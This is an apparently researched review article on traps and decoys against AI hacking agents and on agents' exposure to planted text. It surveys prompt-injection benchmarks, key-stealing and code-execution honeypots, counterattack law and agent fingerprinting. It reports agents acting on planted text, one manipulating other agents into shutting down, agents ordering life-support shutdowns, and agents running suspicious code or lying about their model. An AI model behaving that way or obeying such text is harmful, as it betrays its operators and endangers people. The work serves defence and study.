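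It hadn't tested OpenAI's models either, and Anthropic's Fable 5 refused to carry out the attacks at all. Even an attacker who depends on a commercial model could adapt the harness. If the model refuses after reading a file, the harness can remove that file from the history and retry, or pass the job to a different model. One reader of Schneier's post expected attackers to notice the stopped runs and add filters. Another pointed out that a model without guardrails may be easier to take over with planted instructions. A defender could plant both kinds of text, but none of these studies tested whether attackers who remove one weakness become more exposed to the other.

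A context bomb can also stop the defender's own AI tools. Tracebit suggests choosing topics that affect models the defender doesn't use, and placing the text in a secret that only a visitor listing everything would open. The text might alarm an employee who finds it, so Tracebit also tried a simple encoding that people are less likely to read. In early tests, the encoded text still worked about 90 percent of the time on models that easily decode it.

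### Traps for harmless agents

An agent that shops or answers email encounters text planted by people who know nothing about its owner. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) sorts such attacks into six classes by the part of the system they target.

| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | Text that browsers don't display tells the agent to summarise a page as a five-star review |
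| Semantic manipulation | Its reasoning | Authoritative-sounding praise for a product tilts the agent's summary without giving any instruction |
| Cognitive state | Its memory and learning | A false statement in a company's shared documents comes back later as a fact |
| Behavioural control | Its actions | An email makes an assistant send private data to the attacker |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A fake financial report makes many trading agents sell at once |
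| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising it | A summary presents ransomware commands as repair instructions |

The paper is a taxonomy, and its measurements come from other teams. Its classes overlap, as Franklin and colleagues acknowledge. An invisible instruction to email someone's bank details counts as content injection because of how it reaches the agent, and as behavioural control because of what it makes the agent do.

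The evidence for the six classes is uneven. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps" that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as writing that every type has "documented proof-of-concept attacks", but the paper itself describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical. One systemic trap splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces for several agents to reassemble, and the paper describes it as mostly hypothetical.

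Figures are hard to compare even for the well-studied classes. One team hid instructions in 280 web pages and changed the resulting summaries in 15 to 29 percent of cases, depending on the model. In the WASP benchmark, simple planted text partly redirected agents in up to 86 percent of scenarios, but the agents achieved the attacker's full goal much less often. An attacker may steer an agent fairly easily but still fail to hijack it, because the agent has to complete several more steps without noticing the attack or making a mistake.

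*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an attack on the memory of an agent called Ash. Someone other than Ash's owner got it to save a link to a "constitution" that this person could still edit. The person later added "holidays" to the document, each with its own customs. On one, the Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it tried to. Checking the document when Ash saved the link would have found nothing wrong, because the harmful text was added later.

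Some of the newest models have also faced traps that lead an agent to work out the harmful step for itself. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes simulations with GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra. In most cases where an agent ordered a shutdown, the planted text hadn't mentioned any equipment or included a request for a change, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would have found nothing to block. In one case, GPT-6 Astra accepted that it had received an assignment but said that this didn't override its duty to keep people alive. The simulations may not predict real behaviour very well, because some agents could have treated the shutdown as part of a test.

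### The TRAP benchmark

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) measures how often planted text diverts agents from everyday tasks. The researchers gave each agent 18 tasks, such as checking a calendar or reviewing a job candidate, on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They planted text in places that an outsider could edit.

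Each text tried to persuade the agent to click a button or link to another website. The researchers combined seven principles of human persuasion, such as appeals to authority, with five known ways of manipulating language models. With 18 tasks, this made 630 tests per model:

$$18 \times 7 \times 5 = 630$$

An attack succeeded if the agent clicked, which it did in 948 of 3,780 runs, or 25 percent.

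| Model | Clicked the planted button or link | Completed ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

GPT-5 was both the most capable agent and the hardest to divert. Llama looks almost as resistant, but it completed only 4 of the 18 tasks even without planted text. It may often have failed to reach the button or to operate the page properly. If so, its low diversion rate is weak evidence of good judgement. In another 639 runs across all models, the agent encountered the planted text and then reached its limit of 35 steps. These didn't count as successful attacks, though the user would still have been left without an answer.

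Agents were much more likely to click the same text when it appeared on a button instead of a link. In a comparison using the same email task and the same 35 texts, Gemini clicked the button 66 percent of the time and the link 9 percent. Claude and GPT-OSS each clicked the button 46 percent of the time and the link 6 percent. In the main test, 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures involved buttons. This may be because a button looks like part of the website, while a link looks more like something a stranger wrote.

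The location of the planted text also affected how often it worked. On the LinkedIn copy, text in the candidate's "About" section succeeded in more than half of the tests, compared with 4 percent or less for text in an unrelated post. The agents were looking for information about the candidate's right to work, so they had a good reason to read the profile closely.

Korgul and colleagues also changed a few words to mention the user's task, for instance by offering access to "the event details" instead of "the content". The attack's average success rate rose from 3.3 to 18.6 percent on a calendar task and from 6.7 to 16.7 percent on a food delivery task. These increases are large relative to the low starting rates, but they come from only two tasks. GPT-5's results hardly changed, rising from one click in 35 to two in 35 on the calendar task and staying at zero on the food delivery task.

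The choice of manipulation made less difference. Telling the model to ignore its instructions worked in about 15 percent of runs, while the most effective method, a stock ending borrowed from earlier attacks on models, worked in about 31 percent. Similarly, in Mantis, an instruction worked better when it seemed to help with the agent's current goal than when it openly contradicted that goal.

An attacker doesn't need to know which model a visiting agent uses. Text that worked against GPT-5 also worked against the other models 82.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for text that worked against DeepSeek-R1. The attacker could test text on the most resistant model available and keep whatever works.

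The 25 percent average is much lower than Mantis's 95 percent, but the two tests gave the attacker very different amounts of control. Mantis ran the whole decoy, waited until the agent was committed, and could repeat its instruction, while the web attacker had only one passage on somebody else's page. All six models in the web test also date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the agents people use now. The benchmark measures only whether the agent clicks through to the attacker's website, not what it would do there.

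### Attacks on live products

Security researchers have shown that planted text works against commercial products as well as in copies of websites. Korgul and colleagues cite three cases from 2025. Text hidden in Reddit posts misled Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Invisible white text in an email made Google's Gemini show the user a false summary. A comment thread on GitHub led OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, to an attacker's page that extracted the user's private data.

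Franklin and colleagues describe a fourth case, in which a single email made Microsoft's M365 Copilot send out all the private material it had access to. The Decoder reports that researchers from Columbia University and the University of Maryland got web agents to hand over confidential data, such as credit card numbers, in all 10 tries.

These cases show that the flaws existed in real products, but not how often criminals exploit them. The malware that Tracebit mentions is better evidence of criminal use. In 2025, the security company Check Point found malware containing text saying, to any AI tool that inspected it, that the file was harmless. Another security company, Socket, found malicious packages in circulation with text meant to make an AI model refuse to inspect them. An AI tool that checks software for a company has to read files that criminals wrote, so it is in the same position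 as an attack agent reading a decoy.

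## Attacks on the machine that runs the agent

An agent's commands usually run on a computer that its operator owns or rents. That computer often holds the operator's passwords and anything the agent has stolen. An environment that gets the agent to send out a secret or run a program can harm the operator directly.

Planted instructions can do this, as Mantis's counterattack did, but many newer agents reject them. In late 2026, several security teams had more success with traps that offered something the agent seemed to need and let it work out the harmful step itself, without openly ordering it to do anything.

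### How a reply reaches the operator

A hostile website can obtain an operator's API key by stating, as a login page might, that privileged access requires one. An API key is a password that a program uses to identify itself to an online service. A harness usually uses one to access and pay for its language model, and often stores it where the agent runs its commands. An attack agent constantly meets obstacles like this requirement, and much of its work consists of finding values that get past them, so it may search its own machine, find its operator's key and submit it.

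The other way to attack the machine is through a file that the agent downloads from the target and opens with one of its tools. Some file formats can contain code that runs when a program opens them, and some tools have flaws that a malicious file can exploit. Even if the agent only means to look at the file, the code inside runs with all of the agent's permissions.

In CHeaT, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used lures of this general kind to get agents to run a defender's code. The lures relied on the agent having a command line on the operator's side, which nearly every attack agent needs.

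Agents with harmless jobs are exposed too. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, warns that an agent checking other people's code for security problems can end up running malicious code on its user's computer. This attack uses prompt injection. In a companion brief, the institute names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as possible routes into the machine.

### AgentTrap

AgentTrap (October 2026) tested the request for a secret. Wang and colleagues built a web application with a real flaw that led to hidden text, and put a decoy at a separate address. Ordinary users had no reason to visit the decoy, but an agent scanning the site could find it.

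A language model controls the decoy's replies, using the agent's earlier requests and the current state of the real application to keep them consistent with what the agent already knows. At first the decoy reveals little. If the agent keeps probing with more specific requests, the decoy gives stronger signs of a flaw and eventually asks for an API key. Asking for the key sooner might scare off an agent that was only looking around.

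Wang and colleagues tested eight agents, each with two language models, under four conditions: no defence, a decoy with one fixed reply, a decoy that asked for the key after three exchanges, and the full AgentTrap, which based its timing on the agent's behaviour. They ran each pairing of agent and model three times per condition, for 48 runs in each. The table shows how many of each agent's six runs per condition reached the hidden text.

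| Agent | Models | No defence | Fixed reply | Request after three exchanges | AgentTrap | Keys captured by AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | Claude | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| PentestGPT | Claude | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| pentest-ai | DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| PentAGI | DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Strix | DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
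| CAI | DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| PentestAgent | DeepSeek | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| All, out of 48 | | 46 | 44 | 43 | 38 | 9 |

With the trap in place, overall attack success fell from 95.8 to 79.2 percent, and a key was captured in 18.8 percent of runs. Two of the eight agents, CAI and PentestAgent, gave up all nine captured keys and accounted for six of the eight lost successes. The trap made almost no difference to the other six agents, which succeeded in 33 of 36 runs, down from 35.

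Capturing an agent's key also didn't always protect the application. CAI and PentestAgent gave up their keys in all six runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weaker of the two DeepSeek models, and never reached the hidden text. On the Pro model, PentestAgent reached the text in all three runs, including the one in which it gave up its key. CAI gave up its key in two of its three Pro runs and reached the text in two, so it did both in at least one run.

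Three runs provide very little evidence about any single combination. A trap that captures a key in 63 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of capturing none in three, so zero captures don't rule out a trap that usually works. PentestGPT's results vary in a way that suggests chance played a large part, although the fixed reply may have distracted it.

The totals are more reliable. A fall from 46 successes to 38 would be fairly unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.03 on Fisher's exact test), but the test treats all 48 runs as independent, and runs of the same agent tend to have similar results. The decoy that asked after three exchanges captured five keys. The difference between five and nine could easily be luck, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing the right moment helps. It also used only one application with one kind of flaw.

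### Recognising the theft or keeping the key out of reach

The agents that kept their keys did so in at least two ways. In AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT, the Claude models recognised the attempted theft and refused. Nothing in those agents' software protected the key.

Strix kept its key because its attack tools run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system that cannot reach the process holding the key. Even if the decoy had completely deceived a DeepSeek model in Strix, the model would have had no key to send. Wang and colleagues don't explain why pentest-ai and PentAGI, which used the same DeepSeek models, leaked nothing in 12 runs.

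CAI lost more keys than any other agent, even though its instructions tell its model to check the target's replies for malicious content. It failed when the request looked like a normal part of the exploit. A warning about malicious content helps with text that looks malicious, but many ordinary web services have a field that asks for a key. CAI's developers had reason to expect trouble, because Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning showed in 2025 that text from a hostile web server could hijack it.

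A model that relies on its own judgement to protect the key has to judge correctly every time, and a patient opponent can keep changing the request. A sandbox doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it protects only what is outside it, so hostile code could still read or damage whatever the agent keeps inside.

### ArtexPot

*ArtexPot* tests the second way into the machine, through files and programs that the agent runs. It consists of seven decoy web services aimed at ARTEX. NebuSec, a San Francisco security company, published it on November 28, 2026.

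David describes three types of trap in the set:

- In one decoy, the agent uses a standard tool to recover some files, and a flaw in the tool lets the files run code.
- Three decoys offer what looks like ordinary data. The agent's software runs code hidden in the data when it opens it.
- Three decoys put working credentials behind a helper program from a supposed vendor. According to NebuSec, the agent saw the risk and ran the program anyway, because the reward was real.

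NebuSec tested the first six decoys on an unmodified copy of ARTEX with default settings, using DeepSeek and GPT-5.6. Each model attacked each decoy three times, starting each time from a fresh container, which keeps a program apart from the rest of the computer. NebuSec's code ran inside the container in 33 of the 36 runs, mostly within three minutes and once after 27 seconds. The company used what it learned from those runs to build the seventh decoy, which worked in all eight tests.

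NebuSec counted an attack as successful only if, after receiving a signal from the agent's machine, the company completed four further tasks there with code it wrote after the connection opened. The tasks included running a 1.5-megabyte program. A defender who can complete these tasks can do almost anything the agent can.

ARTEX was much better at resisting planted instructions. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that NebuSec also planted eight prompt injections, and that the agent downloaded seven and acted on none. Another 17 attempts to insert commands into the agent's tools failed. An agent can therefore ignore every planted instruction and still lose control of its machine almost every time, because its work requires opening files and running tools.

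The 92 percent success rate doesn't predict what would happen to criminals' agents. NebuSec picked the six scenarios itself after studying how that version of ARTEX handles data from a target, and many modified versions are in circulation. The two models also had different tasks, so the results can't show which was easier to trap.

The damage was so large because ARTEX ran the agent's commands in the same container that held its control software, the operator's model key, the database passwords and the key that signs logins to its control panel. Everything in the container ran with full administrator rights. The container did separate ARTEX from the rest of the computer, and neither NebuSec nor another team that attacked ARTEX that week showed a way out of it, but the operator's secrets could be reached without leaving it.

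A third team, Café Security Research, found similar problems by reading ARTEX's source code. ARTEX skips the step in which someone could approve an agent's command. It also applies its limits on permitted targets to its own records but not to the commands that agents run.

### Agents that suspect a trap and run the code

Some agents fall for these traps after noticing them, but ARTEX avoided one in a test by Kevin Joensen, a consultant at the Danish company Baldur Security. Joensen (2026) describes in *ARTEX, go hack yourself* how he set the agent on the company's own website, where he had planted a fake leaked key and a script that supposedly decrypted it. The agent fetched the script, asked itself whether this was a trap, and refused to run it.

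Joensen then made his server return errors that looked like an ordinary technical problem. The agent tried to fix the problem, and after several harmless attempts it decided to "just try the flow". That gave Joensen control of a command line inside ARTEX's container. He documented only one run with one model, GLM-5.3, so we can't tell how often the method works. But the run shows that a correct refusal may not last when the opponent can respond to it and the agent is still trying to reach what is behind the obstacle.

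a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran a larger test of a similar idea. Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026), a machine-written news summary, gives the main results. In an offline laboratory, a researcher placed a series of verification challenges in front of a target. To continue, the agent seemed to need to run an unfamiliar program.

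The agent ran the program less than 10 percent of the time when it could easily inspect it, but nearly 100 percent of the time when the researcher scrambled the code to make it very hard to read. The experiment had roughly 100 trials, using models that included DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, but the summary doesn't break them down by model.

A careful person would normally be more suspicious of a program they can't read. The researcher attributes the agents' behaviour to training that rewards models for completing tasks, which encourages shortcuts when a task gets hard. A simpler explanation may also contribute. An agent that can read the program may find the answer to the challenge without running anything, but it can't do that when the program is scrambled. Either way, the agents preferred running the program to giving up.

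The choice also makes sense if the agent ignores what its operator could lose, which includes every password on the machine. An agent told only to reach the target may act as if touching a trap did almost no harm, and then even a small chance of a reward justifies the risk.

### The case for striking back

These results suggest that a company under attack could use the attacker's own agent to shut down the attack, find out who is behind it, and perhaps recover stolen data. In the tests, NebuSec's traps usually took less than three minutes, faster than most security teams can respond.

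The information could also help other victims. The FBI has warned that criminals using ARTEX copied the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial firms. A defender who got into such a group's container might learn whom else the group had attacked and warn them.

There are many possible targets. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet at 8,427 addresses. Most first appeared after the developer withdrew the software. Some may belong to researchers or honest testers, but operators who leave a control panel open to strangers probably don't protect their keys carefully from a hostile website.

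### The law

Breaking into a computer is generally illegal even when its owner attacked first. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access. It exempts lawful work by police and intelligence agencies but has no exemption for victims. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have let some victims enter an attacker's computer after notifying the FBI, but neither passed.

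In *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018), the US Justice Department advises victims of hacking not to enter or damage another network. It warns that doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive, and that many attacks come from other people's computers that the attacker has taken over.

Traps like ArtexPot complicate the question a little, because the defender leaves a file on its own server and the attacker's agent takes the file and runs it. The defender could argue that the only break-in was into its own computer, and that a thief has no right to complain about what is in the stolen goods. This argument gets much weaker once the file opens a connection and the defender starts running commands on the machine that runs the agent, because the agent's operator never agreed to that.

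NebuSec doesn't recommend striking back. It describes ArtexPot as a research project and warns that unauthorised counterattacks are illegal in many jurisdictions. The version it put on the public internet collects basic information and disconnects. 葉 (2026) reports a similar warning from Guy Amir, chief executive of Vision Security, in the Taiwanese news report *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者*. Amir thinks the tests confirm that AI attackers are greedy and incautious, but says hijacking their machines could cause legal disputes in some countries.

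### Hitting the wrong machine

The practical objection is that a defender often doesn't know whose computer is running the agent. For example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from an OpenAI test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face as a partner of the model's developer, and OpenAI didn't publish its account until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

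According to PentesterLab (2026), the agent attacked from an outside service that runs code for its customers, not directly from OpenAI's computers. A counterattack would probably have hit that service first, even though its owner had not attacked anyone. It might also have harmed the service's other customers.

Criminals' agents raise the same problem. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that many of the 1,465 exposed ARTEX panels in one earlier count were on rented hosting. A trap that stays inside the criminal's container may do the hosting company little harm, but a defender can't be sure of that in advance.

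Joensen warns that even an agent with permission to test one company may attack another by mistake, because the first company's old web address may now lead to the second company's server. If the second company retaliates, it may break into a security firm that holds many clients' secrets. In Joensen's tests, ARTEX was quick to consider companies that only looked like its target. He even got it to start attacking itself by giving it an address that seemed to belong to the target.

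Errors of this kind matter much more for a counterattack than for an alarm. Suppose 500 visitors take a decoy's bait and 98 percent of them are criminals. An analyst could dismiss the ten false alarms in an afternoon, but a defender who counterattacked every visitor would have broken into ten innocent people's computers.

### How long a counterattack would keep working

Attackers can also fix the weakness that ArtexPot exposes. An operator who runs each task in a disposable container with no secrets and little network access loses very little when a trap works. The traps target one version of ARTEX, and publishing them shows attackers what to repair. A NebuSec spokesperson answered this objection by saying that secrecy is not a lasting defence. That is fair, since the same flaws were visible in ARTEX's source code.

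Publication also lets criminals use the same traps against security companies. NebuSec says it reported the flaw in the file recovery tool to its maintainer on November 28, the day it published its findings. Legitimate users therefore had no time to install a fix before the flaw became public.

A defender can get some of the benefits without entering anyone's machine. If an agent sends its API key to a decoy, as CAI did, the defender can report this to the company that issued the key and ask it to cancel the key. This could stop the attack, at least until the operator gets another key, and the company may know who paid for the account. If the report is wrong, the company can issue a new key. The law might still restrict asking for the key under false pretences, and using the key would be much harder to defend.

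## Detecting agents, and what decoys add to ordinary security

A decoy can help a defender even if it never delays or harms an intruder, because a visit to it reveals the intruder's presence. Defenders also want to know whether the visitor is an AI agent and which model it uses. Knowing this helps them judge how quickly to respond, which company to contact about the account, and which traps are likely to work, since a context bomb has to suit the model.

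Decoys seem to be good at detecting agents. It is much less clear whether they prevent attacks on an already secured system, because the experiment that compared decoys with hardening couldn't have detected any extra prevention. Alarms are also becoming harder to interpret because companies now run their own agents, which sometimes trigger the decoys.

### Telling an agent from a person or a script

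An ordinary attack script repeats fixed steps and doesn't understand what it reads. If a visitor answers a question or follows an odd request hidden in a server's reply, it is probably a model or a person. Reply time helps tell the two apart. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, found that agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. Speed alone doesn't identify a model, since most scripts are just as fast.

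The characters that CHeaT uses to hide facts from a model can also reveal an agent, as can others that look different only to a person. If a fake password contains one, a person and a model will type different versions of it, so the login attempt shows which of them read the file. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested this by inserting a special character 1 to 20 times at random positions in a password from a hacking practice game. They had a person copy the password from a text editor and compared the result with the output of four models from 2024. Detection rates varied between characters, but some worked consistently on all four models. In a related trick, a web address has an invisible ending, so only a model requests the longer address.

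An agent can avoid the password trap without noticing it. If the agent runs a command that copies the password from the file to the login program, the model never retypes the password, so it makes no mistake. Newer agents also decoded disguised characters in the AgentSnare tests, so the 2024 results may not hold for them.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also suggest using bait so obvious that only a model would take it, such as a link whose address labels it as a trap. Taking this bait is weaker evidence that a visitor is a model, because people in the Honeyquest study often took obvious bait too.

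Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect reliable detection to require several signals together, and note that hardly anyone has tested these signals against advanced agents that try to hide. An agent can hide by waiting before it replies, although this slows it down. Some harmless agents already hide. In a survey the paper cites, 6 of 30 web agents tried to make their traffic look like a person's.

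### A public honeypot for AI agents

Reworr and Volkov, of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, used planted text and reply times to look for AI agents among real attackers. They modified the honeypot Cowrie to imitate a badly protected server reached through SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine. They put text meant for AI models in the server's greeting, in the output of common commands and in some files.

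In initial tests on an agent running on GPT-4o, a message posing as an important note from the agent's user worked better than telling the agent to ignore its instructions. The note worked less well when it asked the agent to reveal those instructions. The honeypot therefore began by asking visitors to run a harmless but unusual command, and asked about their purpose only if they complied.

The researchers ran the honeypot at ten internet addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, they gave it names that suggested sensitive systems, such as a government defence server, and got it listed in two search engines for internet-connected devices.

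| Period | Attack attempts | Followed the planted text | Also replied quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months or so | 8,130,731 | 8 | – |
| By December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| By early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

One of the first eight had a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than 10 seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think this one may have been a person playing along.

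The 14 detections probably came from fewer than 14 attackers. According to the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, they came from seven addresses. Three addresses accounted for ten detections, and two of the three were almost identical, which suggests a single visitor. None of the ten passed the timing test. The three fast detections came from separate addresses in Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore.

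### Why the true number is uncertain

Suppose that $A$ of the $N$ attempts came from AI agents. If the planted text exposes a share $s$ of the agents and wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else, the expected number of detections is

$$D = sA + f(N-A)$$

With 21 million attempts, 14 detections could mean that there were no agents and the test wrongly flagged two attempts in every three million. They could also mean that agents made 1,400 attempts and the test caught 1 percent of them. Nobody has measured $s$ or $f$ on real attackers, so we can't tell from the count which explanation is closer to the truth. The timing test makes false alarms from people less likely, but it misses slow agents.

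The text may also expose a smaller share of agents now than in 2024, because newer models often recognise planted instructions, and an agent that ignores them looks like an ordinary script.

The honeypot also covered only a small part of the internet. It monitored SSH attacks on low-value targets, but a capable attacker may prefer other services. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes an AI-run campaign in 2026 that tried more than 460 targets. Its two autonomous break-in attempts went through web applications, which an SSH honeypot wouldn't detect. Both failed, and the human operator broke into all three confirmed victims by hand.

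Mittelsteadt and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that autonomous hacking agents were "not yet a significant force" in real attacks. ARTEX appeared two months later, so the Palisade counts are poor evidence of how common such agents are now.

### Identifying the model and the harness

Reworr later joined Pasquini and others on *Say Shibboleth*, which describes a method meant to identify the model and harness behind an attack. The method uses traps, which are fake services that require information before they release a reward.

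One service asks the visitor to name its model when it opens a connection. Across three such services, agents gave a name more than once in 80 percent of runs and gave at least one false name in 32 percent. A Grok 4.6 agent introduced itself as GPT-4o, gave its real name once, a few minutes later, and used 69 different names in 123 attempts to connect. False names are usually those of retired models, so the researchers keep a list of common ones and accept the first plausible name that isn't on it. This identified the model in 89 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent when they accepted the first name the agent gave.

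Models also differ in their wording, so the researchers count short sequences of letters in the text that the services make visitors write, and combine the counts into a profile $f$. They compare it with a stored profile $T_m$ for each known model $m$ and choose the model that gives the largest value of

$$\cos(f-\mu,\; T_m-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the profiles used to build the database. Subtracting it removes what the models have in common, and the cosine measures how similar what remains is. The researchers use the visitor's name if it gives an acceptable one, and its writing otherwise.

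The researchers tested this on 15 models in popular harnesses, using seven kinds of task, such as collecting passwords or getting in unnoticed. For the last two columns of the table, they left the task or harness out when they built the profiles.

| Service and evidence | Familiar task and harness | New task | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First service, name only | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| First service, writing only | 45% | 36% | 41% |
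| First service, both | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Second service, name only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Second service, writing only | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| Second service, both | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Random guessing would be right 7 percent of the time, so the writing helps identify the agents, but most of the accuracy comes from agents giving their own names.

Identifying an agent is harder when its model is new than when its harness or task is. The writing comparison always picks one of the stored models, so it can't identify a model the defender has never seen, though a name the agent declares can. In a small public deployment, one trap identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, though the experiments had included neither. Every visitor in the experiments was an AI agent, so the figures don't show how well the method separates agents from people or scripts.

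An agent's harness leaves its own traces. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, so the agent tries to log in with the shortened version. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a command run, so a fake service can delay its answer and record when the visitor disconnects. A service can also check whether requests arrive together or one at a time. Using such clues, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92 percent of runs. They ran Claude Code with only one model, though, so its result may partly reflect the model rather than the harness.

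### Agents that hide their identity

The researchers also told six models to give a particular false name whenever anyone asked. The models did so in 92 percent of runs, and the accuracy of identifying them by name fell from 95 to 8 percent. The accuracy of identifying them by their writing fell only from 81 to 77 percent. This test was probably easier because it used six models and a single task, since identification by writing reached only 54 percent in the main experiment.

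*Say Shibboleth* proposes accepting the model name an agent gives only if the defender has writing samples from that model. This raised overall accuracy against lying agents from 8 to 79 percent. But all the false names in the test belonged to models without samples. An attacker who told an agent to pose as a well-known model would still fool the defender.

In a test with five models, agents gave their model's real name in 14 of 15 runs when a service required it, but in none of 30 runs when a planted instruction told them to reveal it. They still sent 27 replies to the planted instruction that were empty or contained a false name, so planted text can reveal that a visitor is an agent even when it can't identify the model.

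The planted text also exposed the trap. In all 21 runs that the researchers could judge, the agent called it a prompt injection, and in 12 it went on to call the machine a trap. (They left out 20 runs across the whole comparison because the agent had seen the word "trap" in the name of the lab's computer.)

### When a real leak is easier to reach

These methods can identify an agent only if it interacts with the trap. In the four studies of *Optional Traps*, independent researcher Raditio Ghifiardi examined when agents do so. The target was a mock service that held records and had one real weakness, a debugging page that leaked a working key.

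In the first study, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the leak, including a backup file with a canary key. A small model running on a local computer ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests. The result was the same when one decoy could respond with endless false leads.

There was only one run with each kind of decoy. The two runs shared a random seed and used the same number of requests and tokens, so the agent probably did the same thing twice. In a third run, without decoys, the agent found the key but tried the wrong addresses until its time ran out. That failure shows how much chance and limited ability matter with a model this small, not that decoys help attackers.

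Still, the study shows that a decoy can fail because the agent never needs to look at it. Tracebit's stronger agents touched canaries in nearly all runs, but they were exploring a large cloud account. An agent with a short, obvious route to its target has less reason to explore.

### Separating decoys from hardening

In the second study, Ghifiardi put the bait where the leak had been. He ran 60 sessions with a different small model, 20 in each of three conditions.

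| Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed (hardening alone) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gives out a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The middle row shows that removing the real key was enough to stop all 20 thefts. Giving out a canary key replaces the real key with a fake one, so if Ghifiardi had compared only the first and last rows, the decoy would have seemed to stop the thefts.

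Sessions with the same trial number shared a task and a random seed, so Ghifiardi could compare them in pairs. The records were stolen in the first condition and safe in the last in all 20 pairs. If the defence had made no difference, each pair that differed would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 20 going the same way would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.000002$$

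There were no differences at all between hardening alone and hardening with decoys. This is easy to misread as evidence that decoys prevent nothing. If agents succeed at a rate $h$ after hardening and $d$ after the defender adds decoys, the extra prevention is

$$h-d \le h$$

When $h$ is zero, a perfect decoy and a useless one give the same result. The true value of $h$ might be above zero, since no thefts in 20 sessions is compatible with a rate of up to about 16 percent, but the experiment had no thefts for a decoy to prevent. A better test would use a hardened system that agents still sometimes break into, perhaps because it has a second flaw.

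Hardening was also almost certain to succeed, because the leaked key was the only planted way to the records and the agent had just eight requests to find another. *Optional Traps* concludes that prevention comes from closing real weaknesses. This is true of the system it tested, but can't be assumed of a company with hundreds of servers and undiscovered flaws.

In other experiments, which tested CHeaT and AgentSnare, the real flaw stayed in place, so the traps themselves must have prevented break-ins. AgentTrap had a weaker effect of the same kind. These tests don't show what traps would add after the owner had fixed the flaw.

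Detection was the clear benefit in Ghifiardi's study. The canary key detected the agent in 19 of 20 sessions. In the other session, the agent read the canary key but then tried a different, invalid one. However, the hardened system had no alarm, so it couldn't have detected any agent. An ordinary alert for failed attempts to export records might have caught many of the same sessions. The study therefore shows that a canary key can detect an agent well, but not that it does so better than conventional monitoring.

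Another serious limit is the size of the models. They had 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the best commercial models are probably far larger. A stronger model might recognise the canary key or find another way in. Ghifiardi also worked alone and tested one mock service, and nobody has repeated the experiments.

### What detection adds

Hardening can only fix the weaknesses a company knows about. Zeltser argues that decoys can reveal an intruder who entered through a flaw the company hasn't fixed yet, which matters more as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws.

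Detection is also useful against an agent that keeps trying. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling work in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' success. A simple version shows why. Suppose each attempt to pass a barrier succeeds with probability $s$, and after each failure the defender detects and removes the agent with probability $q$. Otherwise the agent tries again. Its chance of eventually getting through is

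$$P=\frac{s}{s+(1-s)q}$$

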